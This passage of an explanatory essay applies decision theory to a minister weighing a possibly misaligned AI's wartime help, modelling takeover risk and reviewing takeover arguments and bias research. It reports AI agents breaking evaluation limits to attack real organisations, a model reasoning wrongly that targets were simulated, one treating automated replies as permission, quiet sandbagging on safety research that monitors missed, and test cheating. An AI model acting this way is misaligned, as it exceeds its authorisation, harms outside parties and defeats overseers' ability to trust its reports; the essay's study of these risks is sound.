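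McMahan also saw how the comparison of outcomes affects the choice between policies. The worse nuclear war is relative to Soviet domination, the more extra risk of domination one should accept for a given reduction in the risk of war. In the minister's terms the exchange rate is 1/L. (Gregory Kavka proposed a different rule, for choices without reliable probabilities, which a later section covers.)

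The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so McMahan was right about how long that regime would last. An enemy regime with capable AI might last longer, since it could watch its subjects without relying on loyal police. An AI takeover also differs from nuclear war because the AI might leave people alive, in which case the minister would be comparing two rulers, and the human one might be worse.

### Could a human ruler be worse than an AI?

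*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI that takes over the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do so. Davidson, who calls the piece a "rough research note", leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

His first premise is that AI systems will, on average, live up to human moral standards better than people do. He finds current models more patient, honest and selfless than people. His second premise is his reason for expecting this to continue. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from them during their lives. AI developers, by contrast, try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor what a system does and even what it thinks.

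But the AI that seized power might not be an average one, and Davidson accepts that this counts against the AI. A takeover would suggest that alignment had failed. AI values are also more uncertain than human ones, so the worst of them might be very bad. His third premise is that the damage would be limited, because a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, and they might still have partly succeeded in giving it good values.

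The fourth premise is that people willing to seize the world are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, traits Davidson thinks are less likely in an AI. Finally, he expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a human who followed AI advice could do equally well.

Davidson gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, and an AI with the resulting drives might use the future for things of almost no value to people. A human dictator with great wealth and no remaining rivals would also have less reason to mistreat anyone.

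Commenters on the forum LessWrong, under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, disputed most of these steps. One argued that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, citing a system that was meant to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers. Another replied that an unintended goal can still be understandable. The first commenter agreed but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand.

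Another objection was that good behaviour in training, like a passed test, is poor evidence of good values. Several commenters thought Davidson's argument holds only if alignment is fairly easy, because if it is hard, an AI that takes over probably has values unrelated to human ones.

The commenters also disagreed about extinction. One said that almost no competent human wants to wipe out humanity, whereas many possible AI goals would lead to it. Someone replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced people at will. The first commenter answered that any survivors would preserve the chance of a better world. Others thought a human dictatorship would be easier to recover from because dictators die and change their minds, but a dictator could ask his AI how to become immortal and secure his rule.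 One commenter on Davidson's side argued that extinction could be preferable to rule by someone who inflicted severe suffering.

For the minister, the objections about training and extinction damage Davidson's case most. The minister's engineers cannot infer the system's values from years of well-planned supply convoys, and extinction would remove any chance of recovery. The dispute about dictators matters less to him because his enemy wants one country, whereas Davidson's human ruler controls the world.

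Davidson's argument can still raise L for an ordinary enemy, because L is a ratio. If an AI takeover would be only half as bad as the minister had assumed, L doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, even though he expects the same from the enemy. The break-even p then rises from 0.49 to 0.91.

### When L exceeds 1

If Davidson is right about a particular rival, defeat by that rival is worse than an AI takeover and L is above 1. If L is 1.5, defeat has a utility of −0.5, compared with 0 for takeover. With the other inputs unchanged, accepting the AI's help is worth 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 and refusing is worth 0.94 × (−0.35) = −0.33. The formula for the break-even p gives 2.4, so accepting is better at every possible p.

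That was already true for any L above about 0.45, but only because kA is 0.5. If a misaligned AI were certain to take over after acceptance (kA = 1), a high enough p would still favour refusal at L = 0.45. Once L exceeds 1/dR, or about 1.11, fighting on without the AI is worth less than 0, the value of takeover, so accepting is better even if the AI is certain to be misaligned and to succeed in taking over.

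The effect of the danger of takeover after refusal also changes sign. At L = 1.5, the value of refusing rises from −0.33 when p is 0.3 to −0.28 when p is 1, because a more dangerous AI is more likely to displace the enemy.

A faction that puts L above 1.11 therefore has no reason to investigate the AI's aims before accepting, so it should have very good evidence about the enemy. Wartime opinion is not good evidence. McMahan suggested that people may need to hate those they threaten with annihilation, and to cast them as evil, to satisfy their consciences. The minister would do better to look at how the enemy has treated prisoners and civilians in territory it already holds.

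### How the curvature of utility changes L

People who agree on what the enemy would take may still disagree on how much losing it matters. Economists describe part of this disagreement with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility can't exceed a fixed limit.

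In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses this idea to ask how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (10% / 1%). In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times as much, and the ratio rises as people get richer.

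At γ = 1, the ratio reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, consumption needs to grow by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should stop at once, because the threshold falls to five and a year of life is already worth more than that.

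Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start, and the largest acceptable risk corresponds to L in the simplest rule. For 10% growth, that risk is 35% when γ is close to 1 and 4.9% when γ is 2. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7%, because utility has a ceiling. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise much more, from 4.9% to 29%, because lives saved and lives risked are measured in the same units.

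*The Economics of p(doom)* covers values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and likewise finds that faster growth is much less valuable when γ is above 1. It also suggests that the few people who decide whether to deploy such AI may have exceptionally low risk aversion. The minister's own γ may therefore be a poor estimate of his citizens'.

The effect of γ is reversed here because the minister's citizens stand to lose consumption, whereas Jones's society hopes to gain it. Suppose defeat would halve their consumption and an AI takeover would kill them. The last column of this table applies Jones's utility function and his value of life to that case.

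| γ | Largest risk of extinction worth taking for 10% growth (Jones) | L for a defeat that halves consumption |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.25 |

A higher γ makes Jones's society more cautious about AI, but it makes defeat worse for the citizens and so strengthens the case for accepting help. At p = 0.3, the minister should accept if γ is 2 or 3 but refuse if γ is 1, because the unrounded L is then just below the threshold.

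Deaths in the war add to L at any γ. If the enemy would also kill one citizen in twenty, L at γ = 2 rises from 0.17 to about 0.21, close to the starting value in the worked example. This calculation assumes, as Jones says his own model does, that a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and anyone who agrees with McMahan about future generations has a reason to think so. People who hold this view should use a lower L.

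## How to estimate the chance of defeat when it feels certain

The general staff puts the enemy's chance of winning at 90%. After eight months of retreat, the minister may hear that as "we will certainly lose", and if he repeats it to the cabinet, they may stop asking what the estimate is based on. Treating defeat as certain would set dR to 1 and raise the break-even p from 0.49 to 0.55. The staff's 0.9 may itself be too high, and that error could be larger than the one from rounding 0.9 up to 1.

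### Turning "certainly" into a number

The staff should first define what it is predicting. "We will lose" could mean losing a province, the capital or the whole country, and L was set on the assumption that the whole country would be occupied. The staff should therefore estimate the chance that the enemy will control the government a year from now if the AI's help is refused. Each officer should write down a probability before hearing the others, because tired generals will otherwise converge on the most senior one's estimate.

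The next step is to look at a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to be a guide. Suppose the staff's historians find 40 wars in which an army had retreated for at least six months, and the retreating side lost 24 of them. That gives a dR of 0.6. (These counts are invented, like the other numbers in the worked example.) An officer will object that most of those armies had shells. Suppose ten of the armies were also about to run out of ammunition, and nine of those ten lost. This narrower class supports the staff's estimate of 0.9, but with only ten cases, one different outcome would have changed the figure by 0.1.

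There is no rule for choosing the right reference class. A wide class includes wars that hardly resemble this one, while a narrow class contains too few wars to give a reliable estimate. If the two classes give chances of defeat of 0.6 and 0.9, the minister should probably use a number in between and check whether his decision changes within that range.

Many wars end in a settlement before either side collapses, which is easy to miss when the question is "who would win?" Finland was close to exhaustion when it made peace with the Soviet Union in March 1940, and it gave up about a tenth of its territory but was never occupied. The formulas include only defeat and victory, so a settlement has to enter dR as a fraction of a defeat. Suppose the staff is right that the enemy would win nine times in ten if both sides fought to the end, but there is an even chance that they settle first, on terms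 30% as bad as defeat. Then dR is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The minister must not make this adjustment to a figure from a reference class that already counts settled wars as wars not lost.

Past forecasts of defeat have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. French generals told their government in 1940 that Britain would be beaten within weeks. In February 2022 American officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days of a Russian invasion, but it held. In August 2021 American officials thought that Kabul might last up to 90 days, but the Taliban took it that same week. These cases are famous because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. The record is also incomplete because a government that believes a forecast of defeat may surrender, and then nobody learns whether it would have lost if it had fought on.

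The staff's own record is more useful. If it gave a 90% chance to 20 earlier events in this war, such as the loss of a town or the failure of a counterattack, and 14 of them happened, its 90% forecasts have come true about 70% of the time. The minister should also ask where the staff gets its data. The AI plans the supply convoys and would gain power if the army's position looked hopeless, and some of the figures behind "six weeks of shells" may come from it. Officers can check the stock by counting the shells by hand.

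### The example with a lower chance of defeat

With dR at 0.6, the war without the AI's help is worth 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88. Refusing is then worth 0.94 × 0.88 = 0.827, while accepting is still worth 0.833. The break-even p falls to 0.10 / (0.49 − 0.176), or about 0.32.

| dR | Value of refusing | Break-even p | Better option at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.55 | Accept |
| 0.9 | 0.771 | 0.49 | Accept |
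| 0.6 | 0.827 | 0.32 | Accept, barely |
| 0.5 | 0.846 | 0.26 | Refuse |

At p = 0.3, the answer changes when dR falls below about 0.57. With dR at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the minister can no longer ignore a disagreement between engineers who put p at 0.2 and 0.4, because those figures now lead to opposite choices. A staff that overestimates the chance of defeat when fighting alone may also overestimate it when fighting with the AI's help, but dA is already only 0.1, so it can't fall much.

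### The certainty effect

The minister may estimate dR well and still give it the wrong weight. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between hypothetical gambles in Israeli pounds, when a typical family's monthly income was about 3,000. They then posed the same problems as losses. In each row of this table, the gamble with the larger amount has the lower probability, and the last two columns give the share of people who chose that gamble.

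| Choice | Share choosing the larger amount, as a gain | Share choosing the larger amount, as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 with probability 80%, or 3,000 for certain | 20% | 92% |
| 4,000 with probability 20%, or 3,000 with probability 25% | 65% | 42% |
| 6,000 with probability 45%, or 3,000 with probability 90% | 14% | 92% |
| 6,000 with probability 0.1%, or 3,000 with probability 0.2% | 73% | 30% |

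The second row is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility theory, that division could not change anyone's preference. Yet 80% chose the 3,000 when it was certain, and only 35% chose it when it was a 25% chance. Kahneman and Tversky used the term *certainty effect* for people's tendency to give too much weight to outcomes they consider certain, compared with outcomes that are merely probable.

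The effect reverses for losses, which are what the minister faces. Almost everyone gambled to avoid a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble had a higher expected loss of 3,200. When the smaller loss was no longer certain, most people chose it. A cabinet that rounds a 90% chance of defeat up to certainty may therefore become more willing to gamble than the extra ten percentage points justify.

The swing between the two columns is the *reflection effect*, in which people who avoid risk over gains seek it over losses, or the reverse. The bottom row shows the reverse, and Kahneman and Tversky explained it partly by the *overweighting of small probabilities*. Another of their problems shows this more plainly: 72% preferred one chance in a thousand of winning 5,000 to a sure 5, while 83% preferred losing 5 to one chance in a thousand of losing 5,000. People can do this while believing the stated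 odds. (Ignoring the odds altogether because an outcome is frightening is a separate error, probability neglect, which the next section takes up.)

### How well the findings have held up

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting only the currencies and amounts. Twelve of the 13 comparisons between problems that had supported the theory held in the pooled data, and the certainty effect appeared in every country. Most effects were smaller than in the 1979 study.

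The reflection effect was the weakest, appearing in 73% of the tests across countries. It failed in the second row, where people split almost evenly over both gains and losses and so had no preference to reverse. But the reversal in the first row, between a sure amount and an 80% gamble, held in all 19 countries. That comparison is the closest to a choice between certain defeat and a gamble on the AI.

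In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reanalysed 39 articles with 14,909 observations of the pattern in the first two rows and found that it depends systematically on the design of the experiment. It is more likely, for instance, when the experimenter divides the probabilities by a large number and when the middle prize is close to the top one. Kahneman and Tversky divided by four and set the middle prize at three quarters of the top one, so the effect may be stronger in their problem than it usually is. The minister shouldn't assume that his colleagues have the bias just because most people showed it in that one problem.

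### A sure defeat against a gamble on the AI

To find out how large the distortion might be, one needs a version of the theory with numbers in it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated one from the choices of 25 graduate students. A loss of size x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent makes each further unit of loss hurt slightly less than the one before. People then multiply this value by a decision weight instead of by the probability q. For losses, the weight is

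w(q) = q^0.69 / (q^0.69 + (1 − q)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

This curve lies above q when q is small and below it when q is moderate or large. The students' answers show both patterns. Their median answers equated a 1% chance of losing $400 with a sure loss of $14, although the expected loss is $4, and an even chance of losing $100 with a sure loss of $42, although the expected loss is $50.

Under the simple rule given earlier, a faction facing a sure loss of L should accept a gamble with probability q of total loss, and otherwise no loss, if q is below L. Under the 1992 model, it accepts if w(q) is below L^0.88 (the 2.25 cancels because both options are losses). At L = 0.5, L^0.88 is 0.543, and w(q) reaches that value when q is about 0.64. Tversky and Kahneman give the same result in dollars, with a sure loss of $100 as aversive as a 64% chance of losing $200. At L = 0.2, L^0.88 is 0.243, and the largest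 acceptable q is about 0.18, slightly below the limit of 0.20 under expected value.

The two results differ in direction because people give too much weight to small probabilities of disaster and too little to large ones. The direction changes at an L of about a quarter, so a sure loss pushes people towards the AI only when the risk they would be taking is already large. For a faction that thinks defeat is a fifth as bad as takeover, the push is very slight and towards caution.

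All of this assumes that the faction measures its losses from victory or from life before the war. A cabinet resigned to defeat may instead measure from defeat, so that victory is a gain and takeover a further loss. The 2.25 then no longer cancels, because it multiplies losses but not gains, and the weights for gains use 0.61 instead of 0.69. The last column covers this case.

| L | Largest acceptable q by expected value | By the 1992 model, measuring from victory | By the 1992 model, measuring from defeat |
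|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The starting point matters far more than the certainty of the loss. Kahneman and Tversky found something similar in 1979. They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more; 84% took the sure 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000; 69% gambled. The possible final amounts were the same for both groups.

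The minister might also win without the AI, and might suffer a takeover even if he refuses its help, so his real choice is not simply between a sure loss and a gamble. If we apply the 1992 model to all the starting numbers, measuring outcomes from victory, he still accepts at p = 0.3, but the break-even p rises from 0.49 to about 0.58. Between those two values, he would accept even though expected value favours refusing. Accepting would then carry a takeover risk of 25% to 29%, so the distortion again appears only when the gamble is large. These figures are rough because they treat shares of a national catastrophe as if they were dollars, and the students never faced a loss above $400.

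### Falling behind in a simulated AI race

Experiments on AI races are closer to the minister's situation in subject, though not in stakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader at the end won a prize of 100 points, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

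The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected a player's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

The reported results come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind, but this was barely significant in one full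 model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds fell with each step behind.

Such a pattern would not have to be a bias, either. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback in this game, so a player who was sure to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. It also earned more each round, so it was the correct choice. The minister would still be taking a risk, because an AI takeover would harm his country just as much if it was losing the war.

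In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The seven models followed different strategies, some responding mostly to the opponent's last move and others to the gap between the players or to the stated risk. The researchers also audited a small model outside that group, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the game only 37% of the time. This work is also exploratory, and results from one model need not hold for another. A minister who asks a different AI for a second opinion could get opposite advice depending on which one he chooses, and he should check that it has the current position right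 before he listens to it.

### From gambles to war cabinets

Most of these studies tested students or online volunteers, and the stakes were small or imaginary. Some evidence suggests that experience doesn't remove the effects. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a pair of problems about the stock market, and 53% chose in a way that violates expected utility theory. They also cite a study of oil executives who, like the students, took risks when losses were likely and avoided them when losses were unlikely. Those gambles involved large sums but were also hypothetical.

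War cabinets differ from the experiments' subjects in ways that could weaken or strengthen the biases. They have weeks instead of minutes, and advisers who can catch an error, but they also face exhaustion, grief and a strong wish to agree. Their members may have careers and lives at stake. A later section covers the separate problem of leaders who gamble to stay in office. The most important difference is that the experimenters told people the probabilities, while nobody can tell the minister his. A mistaken dR could therefore do more harm than any distortion in how he weighs it. Moving dR from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the break-even p by 0.17, while the 1992 model shifts it by about 0.09.

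The cabinet can still easily check whether wording is affecting its judgment. An aide could tell half the ministers that without the AI they have a 10% chance of keeping the country, and tell the other half that they have a 90% chance of losing it, while giving both groups the same takeover risks. If the two groups favor different choices, they should discuss their reasons before they vote.

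## How to estimate the chance that the AI is misaligned

The general staff can check its forecast of defeat by counting shells, but the engineers have no comparable way to determine their system's goals. They can still estimate p by choosing a *base rate*, the share of similar systems they would expect to be misaligned, and then adjusting it for what they have seen this system do.

Suppose the base rate is 0.2. Like a test result, the copied files are evidence of misalignment only if misaligned systems make such copies more often than sound ones. The engineers guess that 12% of misaligned systems would have done so by now, and 7% of sound ones would have, mostly to make backups. Out of 1,000 systems, 24 of the 200 misaligned ones and 56 of the 800 sound ones would have copied files. The government's system is one of these 80, of which 24 are misaligned, so p is 0.3, the starting value in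 the worked example.

This is Bayes' rule, and the ratio of 12 to 7 does all the work in it. If only 1% of sound systems copied files, p would jump to 0.75. The engineers would therefore learn more by asking other users of the same system how often it makes unexplained backups than by staring at the copied files. (The offer of help is evidence too, which the next section covers.)

The base rate is the least certain number in this estimate. The obvious sources for it are expert surveys and the record of what AI systems have done.

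### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey. It was published in October 2025, but the survey took place in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question asked them to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Over a third gave it at least 10%, while 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

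Each participant also got one of three more direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The share of people who answered 10% or more was highest, at 51%, when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause.

The answers behind these medians vary widely. For the most general of the three questions, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high numbers. The audience at that event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are not a random sample. At the low end, Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests,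 put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%.

None of these figures is p. The questions cover every AI system that anyone will ever build, and most of them also cover disasters that people cause by misusing a perfectly obedient AI. They also combine an AI's aims with its ability to act on them, so a 5% chance of catastrophe could mean a 10% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance that a misaligned AI succeeds, or a 50% chance of misalignment and a 10% chance that it succeeds.

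In a more relevant survey question, the researchers judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance. But "at least some" could be true if one system in a thousand did it. The minister may find it more useful that 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI's true reasons for its choices. His engineers already have the system's explanation of the copied files, but most of these researchers would not have expected them to be able to rely on it.

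### What AI agents did in 2026

The researchers answered nearly three years before AI agents began breaking into real organisations during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

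The agents ignored their limits and coordinated without permission, apparently to get a better score. That is alarming, but it is not clearly misalignment in the narrow sense used here. The incident doesn't show whether they would also have taken power from people, given the chance.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident the same month. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that parts of the NSA lost access to in June. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs.

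Bad instructions might partly explain this. OpenAI, one of whose models took the other two actions, points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet, and that AISI lists this as a possible contributing cause. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that confusion did not fully explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

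A base rate for AI systems in general may be a poor guide to any one of them, because models differ a great deal. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the most serious run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies.

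In September AISI published a test of this kind of behaviour, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI gave OpenAI's new flagship model a hacking exercise simulated by another language model, so that no attack could reach a real target, and switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI stated the limits explicitly in the instructions, the model still occasionally broke them.

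By contrast, OpenAI says, based on its tests, that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, because AISI based its scenarios on one kind of failure that had already happened elsewhere, while OpenAI's claim averages over many situations. AISI's scenarios are probably closer to the situation of a minister about to give a system unrestricted access to military networks.

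On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This shows that a developer with strong commercial reasons to release a model took the problem seriously, but it is little help in estimating how often the model failed or why.

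A November report may be more relevant to hidden aims. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on AI safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task may just be too eager, but eagerness can't explain quietly doing a worse job. However, a model trained to avoid harmful requests might hold back on tasks that resemble them.

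### Why a failure rate is not p

The 29.2% is close to the minister's 0.3 only by coincidence. AISI measured how often one model did something across many runs. The minister's p is his degree of belief about what one system is aiming at, and that aim does not vary from run to run. A misaligned system might attack in 0% of runs because it recognised the test, while an aligned but reckless system might attack in 29%.

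To use such a test, the engineers again need a ratio. Suppose they run a similar exercise and think half of misaligned systems and a quarter of sound ones would fail it. Neither result would change the minister's decision, because a failure would raise p from 0.3 to 0.46, just short of the break-even value of 0.49, and a pass would lower it to 0.22.

The ratio may be even closer to 1 than that. The Decoder reports that when AISI checked five models for cheating in cybersecurity tests, all five tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. This could mean that all five are misaligned, or that a model can break rules in hacking tests without having any interest in power. Either way, an instance of rule-breaking is weak evidence that this system is worse than the others.

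The rarity of serious incidents is not a good reason for comfort either. Anthropic found four cases in which its models had reached real systems during evaluations, apart from the one at AISI. After an automated search, Anthropic had its Claude model review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, which turned up the same four cases and nothing else as severe. Four in 9.2 million is not a rate of misalignment, because probably few of those transcripts offered a model anything worth seizing. The four cases are also not independent, because they all came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

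Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's excuse for attacking is that it thought it was in a simulation. That seems right, given how poor Mythos 5's grounds for believing this were. A system that too readily concludes that the people it encounters are not real would be dangerous to put in charge of a war, whatever its aims.

### Estimating kA separately

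The engineers can estimate kA by multiplying the chances of three events, each estimated as if the previous one had happened. They might put the chance that a misaligned system tries to take power at 0.8, the chance that it then gains control of the army's networks and weapons at 0.9, and the chance that it keeps control while people cut cables and bomb data centres at 0.7. This gives a kA of about 0.5.

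This method can easily give too low a number. If the engineers estimate the last step independently of the first two, they will overlook that a system which had already outwitted the army would probably be good at outwitting everyone else.

The break-even p is very sensitive to kA when the other inputs keep their starting values.

| kA | Break-even p | Better option at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | Accept |
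| 0.5 | 0.49 | Accept |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | Accept, barely |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0.20 | Refuse |

If kA is below about 0.33 or L is above 0.45, the minister should accept the AI's help even if he is sure that it is misaligned.

The newest evidence on capability is AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026). AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If AISI was this wrong about a test it designed, an estimate of kA from last year is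 probably worthless.

The test conditions also favored the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no security team defending it, that AISI had turned off one of the standard protections, and that a setup error let the models start with more access than intended. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

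Accepting the plan means giving the system access, so whether it could break in is not the minister's main uncertainty. The result matters more for kR, because a system he refuses would have to break out of its limits by itself. (A later section covers that risk.) The least certain part of kA is whether the system could keep control against people trying hard to get it back, which nobody has tested.

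The cabinet should also avoid counting the same news twice. Ministers frightened by a headline about an AI breaking into a well-defended network may raise both p and kA. The news is evidence about what such systems can do, but hardly any evidence about their goals.

### Probability neglect

Estimating p carefully helps only if the estimate affects the decision. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. In a small study, he asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold difference in the risk changed their answers less when he described the cancer in gruesome terms.

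Sunstein drew on experiments from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's 2001 paper, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. In one, they asked people to imagine facing some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. They asked others how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The table gives the median answers.

| | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
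|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |

A 99-fold increase in the probability raised the price 18-fold for money, but by less than half for the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee explained this with the decision weights of prospect theory, the curve w(q) from the previous section. They proposed that for outcomes that arouse emotion, the curve is flatter in the middle and has bigger jumps near 0 and 1. People would then react strongly to the difference between no risk and some risk, but hardly at all to the size of the risk.

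The evidence for probability neglect is weaker than its fame suggests. In another of the 2001 experiments, most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated that experiment with thousands of people in 2018 and did not find this reversal. It did not repeat the shock experiment. The minister should therefore check for probability neglect rather than assume that his colleagues suffer from it.

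### Vividness is a different matter

People often confuse probability neglect with the supposed tendency of vivid reports to sway judgment more than dull ones with the same content. A vivid report is concrete, full of images and about events close to the reader. Film of a burning town has an effect through vividness if it makes the cabinet raise its estimate of dR. Probability neglect occurs when the ministers keep their estimate but no longer care whether it is 0.9 or 0.6.

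*Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson's 1982 review of experiments on vividness, found that most showed no difference in effect between vivid and dull versions of the same message. The main exception was that single case histories tended to outweigh statistics, but this might have been because people use statistics poorly. Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness might still matter where different pieces of information compete for attention.

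Later results are mixed. In 1988, Rebecca Collins and colleagues, including Taylor and Thompson, found that people expected vivid messages to persuade others, but the messages were no more persuasive than other messages. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly showed in 1993 that vivid details can make a message less persuasive when people aren't paying full attention. A 2016 meta-analysis by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola found that vivid messages were more persuasive on average. So vividness may make a message more persuasive, but not reliably.

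Members of a war cabinet have to divide their attention between information as different as the sound of artillery and an engineer's memo about copied files. The Hugging Face attack is a case history, so it may well carry more weight with them than a figure such as four in 9.2 million.

### Competition and caution

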